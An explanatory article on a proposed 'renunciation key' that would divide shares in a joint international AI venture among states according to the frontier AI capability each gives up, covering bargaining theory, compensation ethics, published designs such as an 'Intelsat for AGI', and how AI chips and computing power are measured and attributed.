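# Allocating shares in a global AI venture by the frontier AI capability each state gives up

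## What the venture is and what states would give up

A renunciation key is a rule for dividing some or all of the ownership of a joint international AI venture among states. Each state receives a share in proportion to the frontier AI capability it gives up, meaning the ability to develop AI systems at or near the most advanced level of the day. Since at least 2023, researchers worried about a race towards ever more powerful AI have proposed that states stop developing the most advanced systems separately and own one venture together. The states would then have to agree on how much each owns. Instead of using a renunciation key, they could divide ownership by money invested, population, use of the venture's products or bargaining power.

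### What frontier development needs

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, specialised chips process an enormous amount of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the weights until the model performs well. The size of a training run is usually measured by its FLOP count, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. The same sort of chip then runs the finished model for users.

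The chips sit in expensive data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, puts 2026 spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, or about 2% of US GDP, and worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion. In May 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States.

Very few places can make the chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander's account of a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, names Nvidia in the US and Huawei in China among the handful of designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. A state that trains no models can therefore still matter a great deal to frontier AI, because others cannot train theirs without its factories.

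People and finished models are harder to secure, because researchers carry their knowledge with them, and a state that holds an advanced model's weights can run it and build on it without paying for the training again. Giving up data matters less, since most of what frontier developers train on is already public, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) notes.

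All these ingredients depend on one another. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that data and algorithms are worth little to a country that lacks the chips and staff to use them. Likewise, a state that gives up all its chips but keeps all its experts loses most of its capability, at least for a while, so capability is not simply the sum of a state's assets.

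### The venture and what a share in it carries

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats a unified global project as one of several developments that could justify relaxing an international limit on AI. Everyone outside the project would stay under the original restrictions. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a stricter version, in which a single secure facility would have a monopoly on advanced AI and training runs above a set size would be banned everywhere else.

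Such a monopoly could become more powerful than any one of its members. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* lists this as a drawback, along with the perhaps unprecedented coordination that a global project would require. A state that has closed its own programme would therefore have good reason to care about votes as well as dividends.

A state's share of the venture's income need not match its share of the votes. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that governments and private investors buy shares in a company that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people do. He gives an example with three classes of share, which all participate in profits but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. The members of a venture could similarly allocate income by the capability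 each state gives up and votes by some other rule, or the reverse.

A share can also include access, such as the right to use the venture's models or to buy restricted chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) sees access to advanced chips as a key incentive for states to join international AI institutions. But chip access is an awkward way to compensate states for giving up AI capability, because unrestricted access would restore part of that capability.

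### The formula

Let R stand for the capability that a state gives up, and let n states take part. State i then receives this fraction of the renunciation pool, the part of the venture's ownership that the key divides:

share of state i = Rᵢ / (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)

In a hypothetical example with four states, State A leads in AI, State B is the runner-up, State C makes chips, and State D has no frontier capability. Suppose that what each state gives up can be measured on one scale, and that A gives up 60 units, B 25, C 15 and D none. The total is 100, so A receives 60% of the pool, B 25%, C 15% and D nothing. If the pool is 40% of the venture, A ends up with 24% of the whole, B with 10% and C with 6%. The members sell the remaining 60% of the venture or divide it by other rules.

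The formula depends only on the ratios between the amounts that states give up. If every state gave up a hundredth as much, the shares would be the same, so the members need a separate rule for how much capability states must give up.

Each state's share also depends on what the others give up. Suppose A halves its surrender to 30 units. The total falls to 70 and A's share falls to about 43%, so A loses less than a third of its share. B's share rises from 25% to almost 36%, although B has given up nothing more. In general, giving up one more unit adds about (S − Rᵢ)/S² to a state's share, where S is the total surrendered and Rᵢ is the amount that state surrenders. With the original figures, one more unit adds 0.4 percentage points for A and a full point for D. The leader therefore gains the least from each additional unit, which is a problem if its last units are the ones other states most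 want it to give up.

### What counts as giving up

R measures the capability a state loses, which is its baseline (the level from which the surrender is counted) minus whatever it keeps. This is different from the value of what the state brings into the venture. A state that melts down 100,000 chips gives up capability but contributes nothing, while one that sends money contributes without giving up any capability. If a state ships its chips to the venture's data centre, it does both, and the members must decide whether they owe it a share for losing the chips, payment for delivering them, or both. Some proposals pay for contributions alone. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaigner's outline, would give AI companies revenue shares for the skills, staff and intellectual property they bring in.

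State D never had frontier capability, so its R is zero and it earns nothing from the renunciation pool by signing, even if it would have built a large programme ten years later. The other members may still badly want D to sign, if only to keep foreign companies from moving their data centres there. They can compensate D from the part of the venture outside the renunciation pool. They can also choose a baseline that counts projected capability, but D's share would then depend on a forecast.

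States can surrender capability in at least four ways, and a unit of R does not mean the same thing in each.

Destruction is the simplest way to give up capability. The state shreds its chips or dismantles its factories, and nobody can use them again. The rebuild time, which is how long the state would need to regain what it lost, depends on whether it can still buy or make replacements.

Handing capability over to the venture is attractive because it preserves the capability's value. The transfer is fairly clear for chips, provided the state that gave them up does not still control the data centre. It is less clear for models, because a state can keep a perfect copy of the weights it hands over and so give up nothing.

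Under a freeze, the state keeps its equipment but locks it or limits its use. *Introducing Plan A* describes a similar arrangement. The US and China move their chips into licensed data centres where each side's auditors can inspect the other, and companies keep training and selling models below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. If the deal collapses, the chips still work, so the rebuild time may be little longer than it takes to expel the auditors.

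The weakest way for a state to give up capability is to promise not to build it. State D can offer only this promise. A promise is also nearly the only option for researchers, because a government cannot destroy or impound them. The government can forbid them to do certain work or let them leave to join the venture.

If the allocation formula counted only the number of chips each state gave up, a state would get the same share for sealing a chip as for shredding it. States would then choose sealing, because they could undo it. The members could give less credit for a chip the more quickly a state could bring it back into use, but inspectors would have to be able to tell which method the state had used.

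### The closest published design

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closest to proposing that states be given equity in return for giving up frontier AI capability. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it as a research note, which he describes as unfinished and expects to be wrong on the specifics. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI" and divides its equity as follows.

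| Holder | Equity | How the holder earns it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion to its equity |
| Other founding members, together | 15% | Invest in proportion to their equity |
| Later buyers: states, companies, individuals | 23% | Buy in stages; only states vote |
| States in good standing | 10% | Stop frontier training; commit no aggression against members |

The other founders are the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to the chip supply chain. MacAskill suggests the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as the supply-chain countries. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to participate.

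The 10% is the part relevant to a renunciation key. Half of it goes to states in good standing in equal portions, and half goes by population. To be in good standing, a state must verifiably not have tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission, and must not have attacked the members, by cyber means or otherwise. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, a thousand times lower, so what a state promises under such a test depends heavily on when it signs.

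The design pays states for renouncing, but the payment does not grow with what a state renounces. Suppose that 150 states are in good standing and that State B, which has a substantial AI programme, has a tenth of their combined population. B receives a 150th of the 5% that is divided equally and a tenth of the 5% that is divided by population, or about 0.53% of the venture. A state of the same size that never owned an advanced chip receives the same share. If the same 10% were divided by how much each state gave up, and only B had anything to give up, B would receive all of it, nearly nineteen times as much. A serious runner-up seems very unlikely to close its programme for half a percent, though MacAskill also offers states in good standing cheap access to models, trade in AI products and commitments to respect their sovereignty. His draft ties votes to equity but lists only a fraction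 of the profits among these states' benefits, so it is unclear whether the 10% carries votes.

The members also agree to stop frontier training outside the project, and the United States has by far the most to stop. MacAskill justifies its 52% share by feasibility rather than by what it would stop, because the US dominates the field and the most likely alternative to his project is American domination anyway. It is also unclear how much the US would give up. Half of the project's computing power would be in the US, an AI company would do the work under contract, and the US could win most votes alone. But the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. Measuring R for the US would require putting a value on those constraints.

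MacAskill took the venture's name and much of its structure from Intelsat, the organisation that states set up in 1964 to own a global satellite communications system. Intelsat allocated ownership according to use, and its owners provided the capital. Article V of the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) gives each participant an investment share equal to its percentage of all use of the satellites, with a minimum share even if it makes no use of them.

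Allocating shares by use, as Intelsat did, is close to the opposite of a renunciation key. Intelsat could measure use again each year and adjust the shares, whereas a state gives up a capability once, and afterwards only its compliance can be measured. Even so, Intelsat's simpler measure was open to dispute. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, reports that the founders first estimated use from international telephone traffic and also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including those domestic calls helped the United States, because it counted calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, and it began with 60.1% of the votes. The later agreements capped its vote at 40%, whatever its use.

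### Benefits in return for restraint

Researchers have also asked more broadly whether states that share the benefits of AI can get restraint in return. Dennis and colleagues see two ways this might work. Governments could make benefits conditional on joining safety agreements. Frontier states could also commit part of their windfall profits and some useful technology to states that might otherwise enter the race. If the commitment is credible, those potential entrants may do better by cutting their own AI investment than by gambling on a winner-takes-all race.

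In that argument, the leaders pay states with little or no frontier capability not to start developing it. MacAskill's 10% works largely in the same way, as does the scenario in *Introducing Plan A*, where other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Under a renunciation key, the largest shares go to the states that give up the most capability, and State D, the typical beneficiary in this literature, gets nothing. The case for conditional benefits therefore supports the key only in part. It gives reasons to think that payments can persuade states to hold back, but leaves open whether the largest payments should go to the leaders.

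Dennis and colleagues also give reasons for caution. Sharing technology can narrow the gap between leader and laggard and so tempt the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided, a result they take from modelling by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. This favours compensating states with income rather than access, although they could spend the income on chips wherever export rules allow. Promised benefits may also fail to arrive. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, and states asked to close an AI programme will know that record. A registered share is probably harder to cancel than an aid budget, but the country that hosts the data centres could still try. Powerful states could also impose new trade controls and then offer to lift them as a "benefit", which would coerce other states into restraint while giving up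 little in return.

Dennis and colleagues mention equal shares, allocation per head and priority for the least developed countries as ways to divide the proceeds, and leave the choice open. They do not mention dividing them by the capability each state gives up. A short search of arXiv and the open web found no proposal to do so, though a longer search might. Hausenloy and colleagues want benefits distributed "equitably" but give no formula.

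Two other plans are similar on votes but not on income. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the US and China at the head of an executive council because their participation matters most. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", bans unsafe training practices. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes that phrase and objects that it is not a decision procedure.

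At signing, allocating shares by bargaining power or by surrendered capability might well give similar results, since the states with the most to give up are also the ones the venture cannot do without. The results would differ later, because a state that has dismantled its programme has less to bargain with. Its influence would shrink if shares followed bargaining power, but it would keep its share under a renunciation key.

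## Should giving up capability earn a share?

There are two main arguments for allocating shares by the capability each state gives up. The participation argument is that a state will join only if it gets at least its reservation value, which is what it expects to get without a deal. A state with a strong AI programme expects more from carrying on alone, so the other members must offer it more. The compensation argument is that if a state takes a loss to make everyone safer, fairness requires the others to make up for it.

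These arguments can support different allocations. The members may have to give a large share to a state that expects to dominate its rivals, whether or not it has any right to dominate them. They may also owe a share to a weak state that would have signed without one.

### What each side needs before it will join

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates reservation values with a simple numerical model. Two great powers, such as the US and China, each hold 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to take nearly everything. The winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and both agree on the odds.

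The average outcome is about 5,000 units, but Forethought assumes that the powers value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Their utility is therefore the base-10 logarithm of their resources, which makes winning worth 4 and losing worth 0. An even gamble between the two is worth 2, the same as 100 units for certain. Either power should accept anything above 100 units instead of the gamble, and an even split would give it 5,000.

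If the leader's chance of winning is p, it needs at least 10,000ᵖ units and the runner-up needs at least 10,000¹⁻ᵖ. At 90% odds, the leader needs about 3,981 units and the runner-up about 2.5, so both will accept any split that gives the leader between about 40% and almost 100% of the total.

That range is wide enough to include several quite different rules. Suppose the two powers, State A and State B, give up 60 and 25 units of capability. The renunciation key gives A about 71%, which A should accept unless its odds of winning the race are above 96%. A should accept an even split unless its odds are above about 92%. If B has four times A's population, a division per head gives A only 20%, which A should still accept unless its odds are above about 83%. If A's odds are 80%, both states would join under any of the three rules, so the participation argument gives no reason to prefer one of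 them.

The range depends heavily on the assumption that utility is logarithmic, though. If utility were the square root of resources, the powers would mind risk less. At 90% odds A would need about 81%, so the key's 71% would no longer be enough. If the powers cared only about the expected number of units, A would need 90% and B 10%, leaving no range to bargain over. It is hard to say which curve best matches how a real government thinks.

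The model also leaves out the danger that makes a joint venture attractive. Suppose both powers believe there is a 20% chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves each of them with 1 unit. If A has a 90% chance of winning when there is no disaster, its reservation value falls from 3,981 units to about 759. The other power may therefore give up less by persuading A that the race is dangerous than by offering it a larger share.

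### What bargaining would select

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one split out of the many that both sides would accept. Take each side's gain in utility over having no deal, multiply the two gains together, and choose the split that makes the product largest. In Forethought's model, if x is the amount that goes to the leader, the quantity to maximise is:

(log₁₀ x − 4p) × (log₁₀(10,000 − x) − 4(1 − p))

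The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) lists four conditions that only Nash's solution meets in full. No other split is better for one party without being worse for another. Parties in identical positions get identical shares. Changing the scale used to measure a party's utility does not change the split. And applying the solution does not lead to new bargaining among subgroups over their relative shares.

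At even odds, the solution gives each side 5,000 units. At 90% odds, it gives the leader about 8,847 and the runner-up about 1,153. The table shows the split at longer odds.

| Leader's odds | Least the leader accepts | Least the runner-up accepts | Left to bargain over | Nash split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 / 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 8,847 / 1,153 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 9,378 / 622 |
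| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 9,847 / 153 |

The Nash split gives each state a share close to its chance of winning. A leader with a 90% chance gets 88%, and one with a 99% chance gets 98%. Bargaining theory's best support for a renunciation key is that the key would come close to this split if each state's share of the surrendered capability matched its chance of winning.

But the key probably doesn't match what states would get by bargaining. In a winner-takes-all race, State A, with 71% of the capability, might have a 95% chance of winning. It would then expect about 94% from bargaining, while the key offers it 71%. Accepting would still be better for it than racing, but it might well refuse, hoping for more. With more than two states, each one's bargaining power also depends on what it adds to a coalition, which suggests a different formula.

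One practical advantage of a renunciation key over Nash's solution is that a newcomer reduces every existing member's share by the same proportion. If the existing members have given up 100 units and a newcomer gives up 25, each existing member's share of the pool falls by a fifth. Under Nash's solution, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a newcomer's arrival can make some parties better off and others worse off. Members who expect the venture to grow may prefer the key for this reason.

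Real negotiations may not reach the Nash split. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* points out that the procedure matters a lot. If one side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can keep nearly everything. At 90% odds, A could offer B 3 units and keep 9,997. When theory leaves the outcome open, as it often does, precedent or an obvious dividing line may settle it. A proportional rule could do well in such a negotiation because it is easy to state and looks impartial, but so could equal shares, for the same reasons.

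### Why the room for a deal shrinks

At even odds, both powers would give up a lot to rule out ending up with 1 unit. At 99% odds, the leader is nearly sure of 10,000 units and has little reason to give up much for certainty. The runner-up is desperate, but the least it will accept was already so low that it could barely fall further. As the leader's odds rise from 90% to 99%, the least the leader will accept rises by more than 5,000 units, while the runner-up's minimum falls by less than 2.

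Waiting reduces the gains from a deal on average, even if nobody knows which side it will favour. Suppose A's odds are 80%, which leaves about 8,409 units to bargain over, and a year of news is equally likely to move those odds to 70% or 90%. The amount left would then be 9,353 or 6,016 units, an average of about 7,685. Forethought proves more generally that the expected gains from a deal never rise with delay if the powers share the same information and update on it rationally.

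A might still want to wait, because its reservation value would rise on average from 1,585 units to 2,306. Forethought argues that B can offer A a larger share now and still be better off, because an early deal preserves gains that delay would destroy. A strict renunciation key makes that offer harder, because it fixes both shares by measurement. B would have to take the extra share from the part of the venture outside the renunciation pool. B would also need to trust A to honour the deal after pulling ahead, and Forethought is fairly unsure whether anyone could enforce such an agreement.

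### Making good a loss

The philosopher Robert Nozick set out a principle of compensation in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If a community forbids people to do things that only might harm others, it must compensate them for the resulting disadvantage. He was writing about individuals, but the principle fits frontier AI fairly well. Most training runs harm nobody, and the members would ban the largest ones because one of them might cause harm.

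This supports proportional payment more directly than the participation argument does. Suppose A, B and C lose $600 billion, $250 billion and $150 billion by stopping, in proportion to the capability they give up, and the renunciation pool turns out to be worth $500 billion. The key then pays each state half of its loss. Any other division would cover a larger fraction of one state's loss than of another's.

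But no state is fully compensated unless the pool is worth at least $1 trillion. If it is worth $2 trillion, the states get back twice what they lost, and the compensation argument cannot justify the excess. The argument therefore applies to the size of the pool as well as to how the members divide it.

The members should also count only net losses. A frontier programme is valuable partly because it keeps a state ahead of its rivals, or at least level with them, and a state loses less of that value if its rivals stop too. If state A spends $50 billion a year mainly to stay ahead of state B, A saves money when B gives up its capability. Counting what each state would lose by stopping alone would overstate what the others owe it.

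### Rawls and threat advantage

*Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite 1955) gives a well-known example of bargaining from strength. Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, are neighbours who can hear each other play. Each would most like to play alone. If they fail to agree, both play at once, which is Luke's worst outcome, but Matthew prefers it to silence. Matthew can therefore more easily threaten to let the negotiations fail, which gives him what philosophers call a threat advantage.

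Braithwaite's solution gave Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, Nash's solution gives Luke only a fourteenth of the playing time, or about three of the 43 evenings.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, objects that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, because a principle of justice has to rank people's claims by relevant facts about them, and their power to intimidate is not one. He changes Braithwaite's example so that Matthew is a drummer who does not care whether Luke plays his violin. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would be fair for Matthew to drum whenever he liked. Rawls concludes that the analysis lacks a morally acceptable starting point, and he cites the economist Amartya Sen for a similar criticism of Nash's solution.

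Rawls adds in a later passage, quoted in Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), that accidents of history should not shape an agreement on a society's basic principles. State A's lead in AI may owe much to such accidents, for example where the chip industry happened to start. If A gets 88% because it would probably win a race, the objection seems to apply in full.

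One reply is that Rawls was describing a just society, while the venture would be a treaty among states that already have very unequal power. State D may be better off with an unfair venture than with an unrestrained race, which gives it a good reason to sign but does not make the shares fair.

A better reply is that the key rewards a state for what it gives up, not for how easily it could tolerate a breakdown. A rule that rewarded the musicians for the evenings they went without playing would favour Luke, who gives up 26 evenings under Braithwaite's solution while Matthew gives up 17. In AI, though, the state with the most to give up often has the least to fear from a race, so the key may still favour the same states that threat advantage would.

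The members could also try to bargain from a fairer starting point. Gauthier (1986) argues in *Morals by agreement* that the starting point must exclude any advantage gained by making others worse off. Forethought's model violates this condition, because the loser falls from 10 units to 1. If the loser could count on keeping its 10 units, then at 90% odds the runner-up's reservation value would rise from about 2.5 units to 20, while the leader's would rise by only about a quarter. But nobody can give the two powers that guarantee, so they would have to bargain as though it existed.

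Agreeing early also helps. Rawls asks which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that powers uncertain about who will come out ahead are in a slightly similar position, so their deals tend to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power. If each side were equally likely to come out ahead, the Nash split would give them equal shares. But states can already see who has more chips and better models, so their uncertainty is limited.

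### Payment for holding something dangerous

Another objection is that the key rewards the states that created the danger. A gets the largest share because it built the most of the capability that everyone now wants to stop. If A's programme exposed other countries to serious risk, perhaps A should compensate them.

The reply is that no treaty prohibited frontier development when A built its programme, and much of it was useful. The other members may have profited from A's models. They may also have no way to stop A without paying, in which case refusing on principle would leave the danger in place.

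This reply weakens over time. A state that built its data centres before most governments saw a serious danger has a reasonable claim for its losses, but one that doubled its capacity after the negotiations opened has a much weaker claim. Compensating the second state would also give others a reason to build up.

### Nothing for restraint or poverty

State D earns nothing under the key, but why it lacks capability affects what the others owe it. Suppose that D had the money and engineers for a frontier programme in 2024, and that its parliament rejected the programme because of the risks. D then gave up years of possible income for everyone's safety, so under the compensation argument it deserves payment. The key pays states that stopped late but not D, which never started, and I find no good defence of that on the key's own terms.

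In practice, restraint is hard to prove, and dozens of governments could say that they would have built frontier AI if they had been less responsible. The members could grant shares only for restraint that left a record at the time, such as a vote to cancel a programme that already had funding. They could also consider what a state could still build. If D could still build a programme, it has a reservation value, and the others have a practical reason to offer it something.

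Suppose instead that D was too poor to build anything. It has made no sacrifice, so the compensation argument justifies only a small share for it at signing. But D would give up the option of ever developing frontier AI, and it could suffer from the venture's success. Dennis and colleagues warn that AI that automates labour could erode the advantage many poorer countries have in labour-intensive work. They also worry about countries that depend on foreign AI systems and have little influence over them. Under a pure renunciation key, D would face both problems and own none of the venture.

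A bargain aimed at states like D would instead tie benefits to safety commitments, so a poor state could qualify even if it had nothing to dismantle. Dennis and colleagues suggest Atoms for Peace as a model. This American initiative promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers.

The members can combine the two approaches by limiting the size of the renunciation pool. If the pool is 40% of the venture and the four states divide the other 60% equally, A ends up with 39%, B with 25%, C with 21% and D with 15%. This gives D a real stake, although D gets the same 15% whether it chose not to build frontier AI or could not afford to.

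### Capability that companies paid for

Governments own little of the capability they would give up. Dennis and colleagues define frontier AI states as the countries that host the companies developing the most advanced general-purpose models. If State A orders its companies to stop developing such models, their shareholders bear much of the loss, but the government receives the share in the venture.

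Suppose private companies paid for 54 of A's 60 units and the government paid for 6. The key gives A 24% of the venture. If compensation should go to whoever bore the cost, the companies should get 21.6% of the venture and the government 2.4%. If the government keeps the full 24%, A's taxpayers gain at the expense of the companies' shareholders, some of whom may live in B or D.

The participation argument supports paying the government, because only a government can sign the treaty and make companies obey it. The state also has losses of its own, including tax revenue and military advantages. These points justify making the government the first recipient, but it does not have to keep the whole payment. The treaty could require each state to pass on income from its shares to the companies it closes down, while keeping the voting rights. Without such a rule, a government could collect a large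 share for a sacrifice it imposed on others, and the companies would have good reason to lobby against joining.

### Lost benefits and threats

The compensation argument and the objections to it both depend on the difference between paying a state for a lawful benefit it loses and paying it not to hurt anyone. A rough test is whether the state would still want its programme if nobody feared it or would pay to stop it. By this test, Matthew has a fair claim for the evenings he gives up, but no claim based on how little the noise bothers him.

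AI chips make the test hard to apply, because a data centre that helps design medicines this month could train a dangerous model the next. The price paid for closing the data centre can still reflect the distinction. Suppose B's data centre makes a profit of $1 billion a year from ordinary customers, and B's rivals would pay $5 billion a year to have it closed. B has a claim to $1 billion a year for its lost business. The other $4 billion reflects its rivals' fear, and B can demand it only because of its bargaining power.

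At the frontier, it is hard to separate benefit from threat even in the price, because customers may pay most for the same capable models that most worry other governments. If the treaty lets ordinary AI services continue below a capability ceiling, states keep much of the clearly harmless income and mainly give up the income from models that are both beneficial and threatening.

Dennis and colleagues point out that AI can help prevent cyberattacks, so a state that gives up its best models may lose protection against them. How much it loses depends on whether its likely attackers give up theirs.

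A key that only counts chips gives the same share for a chip in a hospital's data centre as for one in a weapons laboratory. The members could instead base the size of the renunciation pool on an estimate of lost civilian income, then divide it according to the key. If A still refused to join, they could offer it more from the rest of the venture, knowing that they were giving the extra because of A's bargaining power.

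## Measuring chips and chip factories

Before the members can apply the key, they need a figure for what each state would give up. AI chips are the easiest part to count, because they are physical objects and a handful of companies sell nearly all of them, but no public register lists who has them. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that derives them from company accounts, data centre records and customs data.

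### From sales figures to a common unit

Most estimates start with revenue. If a chipmaker reports $10 billion of AI chip sales in a quarter and its chips cost $25,000 on average, it sold about 400,000 of them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, the figures for Nvidia are the most reliable, because Nvidia reports its computing revenue and has sometimes disclosed how many chips it shipped. The figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least reliable, because they rest largely on indirect evidence.

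Sales figures overstate working capacity because chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. It can take weeks or months after that for the chips to begin running in a data centre. On the day states sign a treaty, some of the chips counted as theirs would not yet be installed.

To add up different models, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The conversion is:

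H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip / peak speed of an H100)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations (calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits) per second. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Converting chip counts into computing power makes a large difference to shares. The journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% by computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. A key that counted chips would therefore give China nearly twice the weight of one that measured computing power.

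### What the unit leaves out

Peak speed is how fast a chip runs when it never has to wait for data, but real chips often do. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia describes two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 chip. Both have the same processor, so by peak speed each counts as about half an H100. But one moves data to and from its memory at 4 terabytes a second and the other at 1.6. Huawei designed the slower version for reading users' prompts, which takes mostly arithmetic, and the faster one for work that depends on memory speed.

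Suppose State A gives up 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and State B gives up 100,000 of the better version of Huawei's chip. Nvidia's chip is 6.75 times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic but only twice as fast at moving data. B would receive about 13% of the pool if shares were based on arithmetic speed and 33% if they were based on the speed of moving data.

Newer chips also improve in ways that peak speed doesn't measure. Epoch AI's index of how well hardware runs finished models accounts for memory and the links between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, on this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the members mainly fear huge numbers of AI agents, H100-equivalents undervalue the newest chips. The index is less informative about training.

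Huawei partly makes up for the weakness of each chip by linking more of them together. Its largest system in 2025 linked 384 chips closely enough to work almost as one machine, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably spend more time idle. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's actual performance is currently lower than its H100-equivalents suggest.

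The members could replace the ratings by having inspectors run the same training job on a sample of each state's chips. A better result would raise a state's share, so no state would gain by making its chips look weak. But the members would still have to choose the job, and each state would lobby for the one its chips handled best.

A running total of purchases includes chips that have since failed or been scrapped, but this is a fairly small problem because most of the world's AI chips are young. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace had always held, chips more than two years old would make up only about a sixth of all the computing power sold. However, a state choosing which chips to surrender would start with its older ones. The formula gives less credit for an older, slower model but deducts nothing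 for wear, so the members should at least check that each chip works before crediting it.

### Location, ownership and use

A chip can be located in Malaysia, belong to an American company and train a model for a Chinese laboratory, so three states could claim it. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) found similar mismatches across the AI supply chain. Of the positions they recorded, Swiss companies occupy nine and Swiss territory hosts one, while Vietnamese companies occupy one and Vietnamese territory hosts four. They warn that neither a company's nationality nor the location of its activity is enough to show that a government has control.

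Customs records give the best picture of where chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records can track chips because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and so cross a border afterwards. The American share is still rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何.

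Researchers can also count data centres one by one, but this misses most of the chips. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, describes an Epoch AI list of more than 60 very large sites, built or under construction, only three of them in China. All the listed sites together have a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in this kind of data as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

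Counting chips by owner roughly halves China's figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. The ownership and customs figures cover different periods, so they should not match exactly. The ownership figure also leaves out smuggled chips, which could add about three percentage points.

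If only the US and China joined the venture and gave up everything, China would receive about 12% of the pool based on the customs figures and about 7% based on the ownership figures. The latter share would be a little lower if the count included American companies beyond the five largest.

Use is the hardest of the three to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers at the end of 2025.

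| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The world had roughly 21 million at the time, judging by Google's holding and its share of the total, so the five leading American developers used almost 30% of them. The rest ran other companies' models, advertising systems, scientific work and other workloads. A treaty that closed only frontier laboratories would therefore take away far less American computing power than a count of American chips suggests.

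Epoch AI has no matching figures for Chinese laboratories, which rent some of their chips abroad. American rules generally allowed this until the US Commerce Department tightened them in November 2026. DIGITIMES's *美國限制中國AI算力外援 星馬資料中心遭波及* (2026) reports that companies now need permission to send the advanced AI chips covered by the rule to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Malaysia has a lot at stake, as CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021.

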